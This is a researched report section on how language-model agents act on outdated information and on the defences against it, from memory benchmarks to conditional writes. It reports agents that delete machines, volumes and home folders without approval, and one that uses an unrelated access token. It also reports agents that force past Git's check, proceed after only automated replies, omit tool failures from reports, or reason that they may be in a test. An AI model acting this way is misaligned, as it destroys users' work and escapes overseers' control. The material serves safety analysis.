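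Agents often find the newer information but still answer incorrectly. LightMem saves notes on past conversations and retrieves those relevant to a question. For 77.5% of the direct questions, the notes it retrieved included the later remark, yet 56% of the answers in those cases were wrong. For questions with a false premise, 99% were wrong. LightMem also rarely corrected its records. When the later remark arrived, the system often retrieved the old note, but identified it as needing an update in only 3.3% of those cases.

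An old fact can mislead a model even in a very short context. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers meant newer statements. They asked 74 questions in each of two conditions. In the first, the models saw the newest statement of a fact and three unrelated statements. In the second, an older, contradictory statement replaced one of the unrelated ones.

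| Model | Newest fact only | Newest and old fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

Every new error repeated the old fact. This may be partly because the newer statements were invented and often contradicted common knowledge. One said that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the older statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of age from the effect of familiarity. General knowledge gives no reason to believe that vol-7 is free, so the effect could be smaller for the storage agent.

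More context also reduced accuracy. When the researchers increased the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens in a history of 455 statements, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, although the newest statement was present every time.

Noticing outdated information matters even for an agent that re-checks. After a second listing at 14:10, the storage agent's context contains both the 14:00 listing, which shows vol-7 free, and the new one, which shows it in use. It is safest for the software to remove the 14:00 listing or mark it as replaced.

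CUPMem, the remedy that *STALE* proposes, does something like this for an assistant's memories:

1. When a new conversation arrives, a language model picks out anything that might change what the system has recorded.
2. The system searches for old memories that the change could affect, including memories on related subjects. News of an injury, for example, leads it to look at the user's routines.
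3. The model decides whether to keep each of those memories, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown.
4. When the user asks a question, the system bases its answer on the memories that are still active and rejects premises that rely on stale ones.

GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7% without CUPMem and 68.0% with it. Most of the improvement came from direct questions and false premises. On unprompted use, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem scored 32% and 43%, well below the 71% and 55% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored without any memory system. Correcting the records evidently doesn't guarantee that a weak model will use them well.

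CUPMem's "unknown" label would suit the storage agent. After the message about the 500 GB disk, the system could mark vol-7's status as unknown, which would give the agent a reason to list the volumes again. But CUPMem relies on a fixed list of the areas of a person's life that can change. A storage account would need its own list, and the designer would have to anticipate the connection between a new server and a free volume, or leave the model to find it.

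### Which models took these tests

The models tested in TicToc date from 2024 and 2025, with o3 and o4-mini among the newest. Related studies have tested more recent models. *STALE* included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, *ContractBench* included Claude Opus 4.6, and the study of returning users included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each test sets a different task, so a score on one can't show whether a newer model would do better on TicToc. The proprietary models among these more recent ones came out in February and March 2026, and the leading companies have since released stronger models.

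Results on the same test can change quickly between model versions. When it had to consult the clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash treated 84% of past appointments as upcoming, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash treated none as upcoming. A newer version can also do worse. In *ContractBench*, GPT-5.1 fell 22 points below GPT-5 before GPT-5.2 recovered. A company that relies on its agent to notice outdated information would need to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

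## Whether coding agents check before destructive commands

The experiments in the last section mostly used staged conversations. Coding agents work on real files, which people often edit while the agent is running, so an agent may delete or overwrite work added since it last checked them.

Most programmers keep their projects in Git, a program that stores a version each time somebody commits one. Anything written since the last commit exists only in the working files, and Git normally can't recover it if it's lost. The command `git reset --hard` replaces tracked files with the committed version, `git clean -xfd` deletes files that Git doesn't track, and `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it. OpenAI warns in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead to one of these commands. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's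 tests and safeguards.) An agent can first run `git status`, which lists most of what the command would destroy and usually takes less than a second, so skipping this check rarely makes sense.

### Training against a simulated user

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company's Codex models for coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. To address this, OpenAI had a second model play the user during reinforcement learning and make conflicting edits while the agent worked. OpenAI rewarded the agent if it finished without reverting those edits.

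OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex in the same way. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the command-line version of the agent now has extra instructions to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

Suppose an agent is fixing a date calculation, and the user adds a function to the same file. The agent might overwrite the file with a version based on its earlier reading. Or it might notice the new function, take it for a mistake and restore the last commit, ignoring the current information it had. Both errors receive the same reward, even though only the first comes from outdated information.

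An agent can also earn this reward without checking anything. It could make small edits instead of replacing whole files, or stop using `git reset --hard`. Those habits also protect the user's work, so a better score doesn't show that the agent checks more often before it acts.

### What the scores measure

OpenAI tests the agent on coding tasks that contain planted user changes and scores whether it leaves them intact. The scores below come from the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A score of 1 is best.

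| Model | Score | Card that reports it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90, then 0.88 | April and July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | 0.83 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | July 2026 |
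| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | 0.73 | July 2026 |

OpenAI gives no margin of error for these scores. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 in one card and 0.88 in the next, so differences of about 0.02 may not be meaningful.

The largest gain came with GPT-5.3-Codex. Training with a simulated user can't fully explain it, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex had the same kind of training and scored about 0.12 lower. The new instructions about conflicting edits may have contributed, or the model may have improved for other reasons.

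The drop in score with GPT-5.6 is also hard to interpret. OpenAI says it tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting to be careful, but trained GPT-5.6 to work more independently and without that prompting. If the scores are shares of runs, Sol damaged the user's work in 17% of runs, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. Sol may have been less careful than GPT-5.5, or it may have done worse only because it lacked the extra prompting.

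The GPT-5.5 card includes a harder test, in which the agent must undo its own changes after a long session while keeping the user's.

| Result | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Kept the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 for keeping the user's work on the ordinary test but only 0.08 on the new one, so the skill did not carry over. The new test requires the agent to find out who made each change. Rereading the files would show their current contents but may not show whose work they are, and the agent's record of its own edits may be far back in its context. GPT-5.5 did much better after OpenAI trained its agents on this kind of task, though it still often lost user work in these deliberately difficult cases.

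### Virtual machines the user had not named

The GPT-5.6 card also describes a case at OpenAI. A user authorised an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers), which the card numbers 1, 2 and 3. The agent looked for those names in one group of machines and couldn't find them. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed the programs running on them and force-removed their worktrees, which are extra working copies of a Git project. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

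The agent's main failure was not checking whether the user wanted machines 5, 6 and 7 deleted. It also ignored the result of its search, which had just shown that the named machines weren't there. That was a reason to stop, and searching again would only have given the same result.

Git might have prevented part of the error. Its command for removing a worktree fails if the worktree contains uncommitted changes, unless the caller adds a "force" option. If the agent used that command, it must have added the option, which turned off a check that would have protected the work on machine 6. The published account doesn't show which command the agent used, because it is a short summary from OpenAI's monitoring system and not the full log.

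OpenAI also compared Sol with GPT-5.5 on a large number of its internal coding sessions:

1. It took the conversation from a past session up to a certain point.
2. Each model produced the next turn from there. A language model played the part of the tools, using a copy of the code and a record of earlier tool results.
3. A monitor graded each turn for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

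Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase in real internal use. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish and a tendency to treat actions as allowed unless clearly prohibited. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings caused part of the increase.

The rates were low. In a later comparison on 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 73 flags at level 3 or above for Sol, about one in 740 tasks, and 34 for GPT-6 Astra, about one in 1,600. These flags also cover leaked data, misused passwords and disabled safeguards, so deletions must be rarer. The simulated tools are a particular weakness for studying re-checks. If the agent lists the machines again, a model reconstructs the answer and may leave out a change made after the original session.

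### Tests of the newest model

Astra's card also reports a test that uses workplace software such as e-mail, project management and sales tools. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, but each can be done safely. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these cases and Astra in 0.0%. The setting differs from that of the test with planted edits, so these results can't be added to the table of scores above.

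When the models also had written rules about when to stop and get the user's approval, the destructive-action rate fell to 0.0% for Sol as well. The rules also reduced Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Many of Sol's failures in these tasks therefore came from lacking, or not applying, a policy about when to ask.

Astra's low rates warrant some caution because its reasoning sometimes included the possibility that it was in a test. This happened in 9.6% of tasks in the simulated coding sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. But a model may treat a situation as a test without any mention of it in its reasoning.

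Two further tests concern dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. In one, something changed while the agent was working, such as the user withdrawing a permission. The agent responded properly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. Of OpenAI's published tests, this is the closest to the problem of outdated observations. But the sample is small, and 17 successes out of 17 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

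In the other test, the agent did a series of tasks during which its authority often changed without anyone saying so. OpenAI found moderate overstepping in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten, but found no severe cases. A longer series gives the agent more chances to overstep, which would raise the rate from 8.6% to about 14% if every task carried the same risk. The rest of the increase may come from the agent losing track of which limits apply to which task, which resembles the effect of a second task on instructions, but the test wasn't designed to separate these two explanations.

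### When agents check or ask too much

An agent can also waste time on checks that couldn't change its decision, or interrupt the user with needless questions, but there is less evidence about this. The GPT-5.6 card includes a test for agents that ask permission when the task is clear and no rule requires it, which OpenAI classes as a way of avoiding the task. OpenAI uses the test to see whether a monitor can detect this behaviour, so the results don't show how often it occurs.

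For the test with planted edits, OpenAI reports how often the agent left the user's changes alone, and also how often it both did that and completed the task correctly. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44 on the second measure. If the scores are shares of runs, Sol left the user's changes alone in 83% of runs, but in 39% of all runs it did so and still failed the task. In some of those failed runs the agent may have been too cautious to finish, but in others the task may have been too hard.

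This combined score is useful because an agent that never edits a file would score 1 for avoidance but 0 on the combined score. Neither score counts repeated checks, such as reading the same unchanged file five times, so an agent could do well on both and still be slow.

Asking for permission also doesn't help if the agent doesn't wait for an answer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated security challenges that prohibited attacking outside systems. According to the Astra card, the model often asked for permission before certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated.

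### Deleted home directories

Three days after the GPT-5.6 card appeared on 9 July 2026, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded complaints from several developers that the model had deleted their files and, in some cases, whole databases. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it does not independently confirm the complaints.

The Decoder reported OpenAI's explanation that the deletions happened in "a handful" of cases, when users gave the agent full access to the computer without a sandbox, the barrier that normally limits what an agent can reach. OpenAI said the model tried to change HOME, a setting that tells programs where the user's personal folder is, to point to a temporary folder, then accidentally deleted the real home folder.

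OpenAI's explanation, as reported, doesn't include the exact commands, but the following invented sequence would have this effect:

1. The agent sets HOME to a scratch folder so that a test won't touch the user's files.
2. It runs the test.
3. It cleans up by deleting whatever folder HOME points to.

If the command that sets HOME to the scratch folder fails, the later deletion erases everything in the user's home folder. The same happens if the agent's software runs each command in a new session, because the setting is lost when the first session ends. The agent's context would still contain the command, but this shows only that the agent tried to change HOME, not that the change was still in effect when the deletion ran.

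The agent could have printed the value of HOME immediately before deleting anything, which takes milliseconds. It seems most likely that it never checked the value at all, but the explanation doesn't give enough detail to decide. The agent may instead have printed the right value in an earlier session and relied on that, in which case the check was out of date.

It also doesn't explain some of the complaints. Deleting a home folder would destroy a small database stored in it, but not a company database on another machine. If the complaints about company databases are accurate, those losses must have had another cause.

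The default sandbox restricts the agent's edits to its working folder, so it should have blocked the deletion of the rest of the home folder. The deletion therefore happened because the agent made a mistake and the user had removed that restriction. The Decoder quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "makes an honest mistake" and that this shouldn't happen even with full access. OpenAI was steering users towards safer settings and adding safeguards, and it expected to publish a post-mortem within days.

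### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was running in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account of what happened:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials.
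2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.
3. It searched for a way to do this and found an access token in a file that had nothing to do with the job. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes.
4. It sent a single delete request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

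The agent had assumed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment, but it held the company's live data. The agent didn't look up the volume and what used it, which would have tested the assumption. A rule telling the agent to repeat old checks wouldn't have helped, because there was no earlier check to repeat.

The infrastructure made this mistake much more damaging. The request would have failed if the token had been limited to web addresses, and a delay before permanent deletion would have given somebody time to cancel it. Railway also kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the request destroyed both. PocketOS's newest separate backup was about three months old.

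Railway later recovered the data, though the deletion had at first looked irreversible. A provider's staff can sometimes reverse a deletion that an agent can't. The agent could not have known that this one was recoverable when it sent the request, and PocketOS had to deal with customers whose recent bookings were missing until then.

### What a confession can show

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed instead of verifying and listed the safety rules it had broken. Many people quoted this reply as an explanation of the incident.

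A reply like this is weak evidence of why the model deleted the data. The model writes it, like any other text, from what is in its context, which by then included the delete request, the news that the data was gone and a demand for an explanation. Another model that had played no part in the deletion could read the same log and write an equally convincing confession. The model also has no record of the computations that led to its choice, only the text that remains, and a plausible explanation based on that text may be wrong about what influenced the choice.

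Models also misreport much simpler matters. In one test in the Astra card, the task called for a web search but the search tool was broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final answer in 77.8% of runs. Astra failed to mention it in 1.6%, so newer models may give more reliable reports. However, reporting that a tool failed is easier than identifying why one chose an action.

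An engineer can check some parts of an agent's confession against the log. If the agent writes that it never looked up the volume, the engineer can search the log for a lookup and use the result, rather than the confession, as evidence for classifying the check as never made. But the engineer can't confirm from the log that the agent assumed the volume was only for testing.

An experiment could test the cause more directly. An engineer would recreate the situation just before the deletion in a simulated account and run the agent from there many times, adding a line to the context in half of the runs to show that the volume held live data. If the agent deleted the volume much less often in those runs, missing information was probably an important cause. If it deleted the volume about as often, the agent was likely to ignore the result of a check, and making it check first would not be enough.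 Because the original deletion was a single run, the experiment would show what tends to cause such deletions, not exactly what caused that one.

### Why incidents give no failure rate

We can't work out from public incidents how often agents skip a check before a destructive command, because we don't know how many such commands they ran or how many of those followed a suitable check. If OpenAI's "handful" of deletions means five, that could be five in 10,000 sessions with full access or five in 10 million.

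Incident reports also leave out unchecked commands that did no harm. An agent that never checked before deleting volumes, at the 9.5% risk that vol-7 carried at 14:10, would make nine or ten harmless deletions for each one that lost data. Nobody would report the harmless ones, even though the agent made the same mistake each time. Losses that a backup repaired within minutes are also less likely to reach the news than a company losing its live data.

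Incident counts can't show which model is safest. A popular model can produce more incidents than a rarely used one that fails ten times as often, and people may give more access to a model they trust. Incidents show that these failures happen outside tests, and their details can show which safeguards were missing.

A company that runs its own agents can do better because it has the logs. It can count how many of a month's destructive commands, including those that did no harm, followed a successful check of the same target. It would also need to record how long before the command each check ran.

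## Changes between the check and the action

An agent that checks the right volume immediately before deleting it still can't see what happens between the check and the deletion. Programmers call this problem time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. The check-use gap starts when the storage service reads the volume's state and ends when the service applies the deletion. In between, the answer has to reach the agent, the model has to write its next command, and the command has to reach the service. The gap usually lasts seconds or less, whereas the information covered in "Whether language-model agents notice that information is out of date" ages more slowly.

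Suppose the agent lists the volumes again at 14:10, sees that vol-7 is free and sends the delete command, which takes effect three seconds after the listing. If hazards arise at a rate of 0.01 per minute, the chance that a machine attaches the volume in those three seconds is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. With $1,000 at stake, the expected loss is $0.50. Any number of earlier listings showing the volume free would leave this loss unchanged, because they were all made before the three seconds began.

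Listing the volumes again doesn't help, because even if the new listing is clear, another three seconds pass while the agent sends the delete command. The agent has spent another $1 and still faces an expected loss of $0.50. Extra listings can catch an attached volume that an earlier one missed, but they can't remove the delay between the last listing and the deletion.

An expected loss of fifty cents is small compared with a $10 saving, but a company that deleted 2,000 volumes this way should expect to destroy about one database. If the records were worth more than about $20,000, the risk from the three-second gap alone would be reason enough not to delete vol-7.

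The storage service can remove the gap by combining the check and the action. Suppose it accepts the command "delete vol-7 if no machine has attached it" and performs the test and the deletion as one uninterruptible, or atomic, step. If the database server attaches the volume first, the service refuses to delete it. If the deletion comes first, the server finds no volume to attach. No customer records are lost either way. A commit guard is a test like this, run by the system that applies the action.

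### How a model's thinking time opens the gap

Ordinary programs can also have a gap between checking something and using it. A program may check a file by name and then open it by name, but by then the name may refer to a different file. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual defences, which are to keep a handle to the file itself instead of relying on its name, or to combine the check and the use in one operation. The gap is much longer for a language-model agent than for most programs because the model must read the result of the check and decide what to do next.

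*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined how many everyday tasks leave a gap between a check and an action that relies on it. The researchers started with 97 simulated tasks involving banking, messaging, travel and office work, and kept the 66 that needed at least two tool calls. Judging by hand, they found that in 56 of the 66, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read. Such gaps are therefore common, but the count does not measure how often they cause harm, because a gap is harmful only if something changes during it.

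They tried three defences on an agent running GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the request.** Another prompt reworded the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of plans with a gap fell only from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the plan.** A monitor looked for pairs of tools that could create a gap. It detected 25% of the gaps in the reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. It relied on the tools' descriptions and took no account of the user's request.
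- **Fusing tools.** The software ran both tools in one call, without returning to the model in between. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences in place, the share of completed runs that contained a gap fell from 12% to 8%. With 66 tasks, that is about eight runs falling to five, which could easily be chance. The paper doesn't explain why only 12% of runs contained a gap when 55 of the 66 plans did.

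Fusing the tools had the clearest effect. At vol-7's hazard rate, shortening the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds reduces the expected loss from 28 cents to about 1 cent. Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused tools as atomic, but another program could still make a change in the remaining 0.07 seconds. A fused tool also has to include the decision the model would have made between the two calls. The check is useless if the tool lists the volumes and then deletes vol-7 regardless of what the listing shows.

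### Web pages that change before the click

An agent that operates a web browser reads a page, plans for several seconds and then clicks, while the page goes on changing. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. The changes were of three kinds:

- **Layout:** something else moved to the place where the agent was about to click.
- **Data:** a value changed after the agent had read it. In one case, a ticket price rose from $500 to $700, although the user had told the agent to buy only at $600 or less.
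- **Expiry:** something with a time limit, such as a login code, ran out before the agent used it.

All ten agents failed every test that involved changed data or expiry, and seven also failed every layout test. The other three choose a page element, such as a particular button, instead of a screen position. If the button moves, they still click the right one, and if it disappears, the click usually fails harmlessly. This doesn't help when the button stays in place but the price changes.

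These tests don't show how often pages change between the check and the action in normal use, because the researchers set the timing on their own pages and chose real websites that change every few seconds. Some failures were also trivial, such as reporting a share price a few seconds old.

Jiang and colleagues then added a defence to one of the agents:

1. When the agent reads the page, the software starts to record changes in the page's text, structure and layout.
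2. The model plans its next action while the recording continues.
3. Just before the action, the software looks at the record. If it is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels the action and tells the user that the page has changed.

Each of the 14 cases was run ten times. The agent made the error in all 14 cases without the defence and in none with it. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. An agent can't avoid this error by being careful, because the page changes after the agent last checks it.

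The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. It shortened the gap between the check and the action from about 10 seconds, the time spent planning, to about 0.13 seconds. Even when the researchers timed changes to arrive near the end of planning, only 2 or 3 in 1,000 got through.

The zero error rate covers only wrong actions. This agent stops for any recorded change, including a refreshed advertisement, and the paper acknowledges that this will cause needless pauses but doesn't measure how many. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar method for agents that operate a whole desktop, where the gap between screenshot and click is more than three seconds. The software takes a fresh screenshot just before each click and compares it with the old one. The comparison has to ignore harmless movement such as a blinking cursor or a clock.

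Neither defence makes the check and the click a single step. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action with a precondition, for example that the button is still the same one, and carry it out only if the precondition holds. Databases have long offered conditional actions like this.

### Conditional writes

A program can lock a database record before changing it, which makes other programs that need the record wait. Optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson described in 1981, avoids the wait. The program works without a lock, and before saving its changes, the database checks whether anything the program read has changed since. If not, the database saves the changes; otherwise, the program starts again.

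The optimistic method suits agents because they may take a long time to act. If the storage agent locked vol-7 while it waited two hours for a manager's approval, no machine could use the volume during that time. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, add that an agent may draw on several databases, documents and outside services, and that a single open transaction can't cover them all.

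Many systems implement the test with version numbers. Each record has a number that goes up with every change, and a program can make its write conditional on that number:

`UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true WHERE id = 5 AND version = 17`

If somebody has changed the record, its version is now 18, so no record matches the condition and the command does nothing. Web services can offer the same protection through the If-Match request header. The service attaches a tag to each record it sends out, the program sends the tag back with its change, and the service rejects the change if the tag is out of date.

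Starting again can take a lot of computation for a language-model agent, because the model has to redo its work. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) compared locking with a test at the end in a scenario where one agent edits a document and another reviews it. Both methods discarded the reviewer's work in every session, after the model had produced it.

### Three guards for one snapshot

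A version number shows that a record has changed, but not whether the change matters. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces ShiftGuard, a test of how much this affects an agent. It covers 16 operations on computer systems, such as restarting a job, deleting a stored file and granting somebody access. For each operation, the test pairs changes that make the action unsafe with changes that leave it safe, then runs the same action through different guards.

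In one of the operations, an agent wants to promote a snapshot, which means making a saved copy of some data the official one. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, that policy allows the promotion and that the record is at version 17. Something then changes before the promotion takes effect. The guards test different things:

- The any-change guard blocks the promotion if anything in the system has changed.
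- The version guard blocks it if the snapshot's own record has a new version.
- The precondition guard ignores version numbers and tests the facts that make the promotion safe: the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it, policy allows the promotion and the data are intact.

| Change during the gap | Any-change guard | Version guard | Precondition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation (version 18) | Block | Block | Block |
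| Somebody updates an audit field (version 18) | Block | Block | Allow |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere (still version 17) | Block | Allow | Allow |

Likewise, if a colleague renamed vol-7 just after the 14:10 listing, the version guard would block the deletion and the precondition guard would allow it.

Zheng and colleagues tested the guards on the PostgreSQL database and forced each change to happen between the check and the action. In 1,600 trials with a harmful change, all three guards prevented every unsafe write. In another 1,600 trials with a harmless change, the any-change guard blocked every action, the version guard blocked 80% and the precondition guard blocked none.

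The 80% follows from the mix of test cases. The change affected the record itself in 1,280 of the harmless trials and something else in the other 320. The version guard blocked all 1,280 and none of the 320. In a system where most changes affect other records, the guard would cause far fewer needless blocks. In a second set of tests, other programs made changes at random times. Under the heaviest traffic, the version guard needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when one change in ten was harmless and 45.5% when seven in ten were.

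Over all the forced trials, the agent's task was safely completed in 74.4% of cases with the precondition guard, 38.1% with the version guard and 29.0% with the any-change guard. Each figure includes about 700 trials in which the guard blocked the action but the record still ended in the right state, for instance because another program had already done the job.

The version guard took a median of 0.10 milliseconds and the precondition guard took 0.19. Locking also worked when the software took the lock only after the model had decided what to do, then re-read the record and wrote to it. This prevented every unsafe write in the forced trials and took about half a millisecond. Locks are therefore impractical only if the agent holds them while waiting for the model or a person to decide.

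### When a separate re-read is good enough

On systems that don't support conditional writes, the software can still re-read the record just before the write and go ahead only if the preconditions hold. Zheng and colleagues tested this method. In the forced trials, 45.5% of all writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check at all, but under random traffic the figure was never above 0.2%.

In the forced trials, each change came between the re-read and the write, so the re-read couldn't detect it. Of the 3,520 trials, 1,600 (45.5%) had a harmful change, and the re-read missed all of them. These trials show that the gap exists, but not how often changes occur in it.

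Under random traffic, most changes arrived during a pause of up to 0.3 seconds that simulated the agent's thinking. The re-read came after the pause and caught those changes, leaving only a fraction of a millisecond before the write. At the heaviest load, about 78% of attempts met a change during the 0.3-second pause, which implies about five changes a second to each record. The chance of a change in a given 0.3 milliseconds is then about 0.15%, close to the highest rate the researchers observed.

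So a re-read by software can be good enough where changes are rare and a mistake is tolerable. A re-read by the model may not work as well. If the storage agent lists the volumes in one tool call and deletes vol-7 in the next, no check catches a change made while the model is thinking between the two calls. That is closer to the tests without a check, in which up to 66% of writes were unsafe with a pause of only 0.3 seconds. However, those records changed about five times a second, while vol-7 changes about once in 100 minutes.

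The traffic was random, so changes were no more likely to fall between the check and the action than at any other time. Real changes may be less random. If a scheduled job attaches free volumes at 14:10 every day and the agent starts its clean-up at the same time, the risk will be higher than an estimate based on the average rate. An atomic guard works regardless of when changes occur.

### Where the version number comes from

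A version guard needs the number of the version the agent read. Relying on the model to include that number in its command is unsafe. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, doing so led to an unsafe write in 4.9% of decisions by three small models. There were no unsafe writes when the surrounding software recorded the version at the time of the read and supplied it to the guard.

The errors came from models that miscopied the version number. Suppose the model reads version 17 but writes 18 in its command. If the snapshot then fails validation, its record moves to version 18, so the numbers match and the promotion goes ahead. Phi-4-mini miscopied the number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number more accurately, and at most 1.1% of their decisions led to unsafe writes.

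Software can record only the reads that pass through it. *CoAgent* (2026) cites S-Bus, a system that uses each agent's network traffic to reconstruct what the agent has read. S-Bus failed to detect 74% of the reads on a set of programming tasks. For example, an agent that opens a file with a general shell command may leave no record of which version it read. The designer would then need to offer a dedicated tool for reading, or use a precondition guard, which doesn't depend on what the agent read.

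The researchers also considered using the model's confidence to decide which actions need a guard. Each model gave a confidence level with its proposal, but these levels hardly distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones. The AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and 87% of the proposals fell in the highest of ten confidence bands. Even a model with perfect judgement would do no better than chance in these tests, because the record it saw looked the same in the safe and unsafe cases.

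### Hazards that the conditions leave out

The precondition guard protects only against hazards written into its conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested this by introducing errors into the conditions and repeating the 1,600 trials with a harmful change.

| Error in the guard | Unsafe writes allowed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| No test that the data are intact | 0% |
| No test that the job is still to be done | 10% |
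| No test of the record's operating state | 16.2% |
| No test that policy allows the action | 20% |
| Policy read from an outdated copy | 20% |
| Conditions tested on a different record | 36.2% |

Removing the test for intact data did no harm because another condition happened to catch the same cases. One-fifth of the harmful changes were policy changes, so a 20% miss rate means the guard missed all of them. Reading the policy from an outdated copy was as bad as not testing it, because the guard itself was then using stale data, and testing the wrong record was even worse.

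The tests also included five hazards that the original conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval. The precondition guard let all five through in every trial. The version guard and the any-change guard blocked the three that altered the record. All three guards missed the other two, which were recorded in other tables: a new job that needed the file the agent was deleting, and a shortage of spare capacity.

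The choice between a version guard and a precondition guard therefore depends on how complete the conditions are. Suppose vol-7's record has changed since the listing but all the stated conditions still hold. At the stakes used earlier ($10 against $1,000), the company should use the version guard if more than about 1% of such changes are harmful for a reason nobody listed. The threshold is lower if a person can review the change and approve a second attempt, because a needless block then costs less than $10.

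Adding a missing condition does not always fix a guard. To repair the guard for the deletion that overlooked a new job, Zheng and colleagues first added a test that no job referred to the file. This worked when the job's reference was already in the database, but failed in all 100 trials in which the reference arrived while the deletion was starting. In those trials, the database ran the test on a snapshot of the data from just before the reference appeared. The repair succeeded only when adding a reference and deleting the file both required locking the file's record first. The locking added about 0.2 milliseconds.

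The storage service could have the same problem. If it keeps its list of attachments separately from its list of volumes, a delete command that checks both may still miss an attachment in progress. To prevent this, the service would have to change both the attach and delete commands to take the same lock, which an agent's designer usually can't do alone.

### Approvals that no longer hold

Permission can also lapse between the check and the action, and it is often stored in a different system from the record. Zheng and colleagues tested a guard that requested permission from a separate service and then made the write. It failed in every forced trial in which somebody withdrew permission between those two steps.

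*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a case in which an agent prepares a new version of a program for release and somebody then revokes the approval. The program hasn't changed, so a version check passes and the release goes ahead without permission. The paper also lists 17 published security notices about three agent products. In 12 of them, an approval didn't cover what the agent actually did, and in the other five, it remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. Those five show that deployed products have had faults of this kind, but not how often anyone was harmed.

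Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks with the authorisation rule stated in the prompt. When approval changed without any signal, all five usually completed the task without valid authority, even when they could have discovered the change by looking. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these errors in the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer in Qwen and Gemma. In programming tasks, an ordinary version check let through all 12 releases whose approval had been revoked, while a guard that also checked approval at the moment of release blocked them all.

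The guard has to find one approval that meets every condition, because different approvals can satisfy separate tests. Suppose one manager approves the deletion of vol-7 at version 7. The volume changes to version 8, and a second manager approves the deletion at that version and then withdraws. The first manager's approval passes a test for a live approval, and the second's passes a test for a match with the current version, but no live approval covers version 8.

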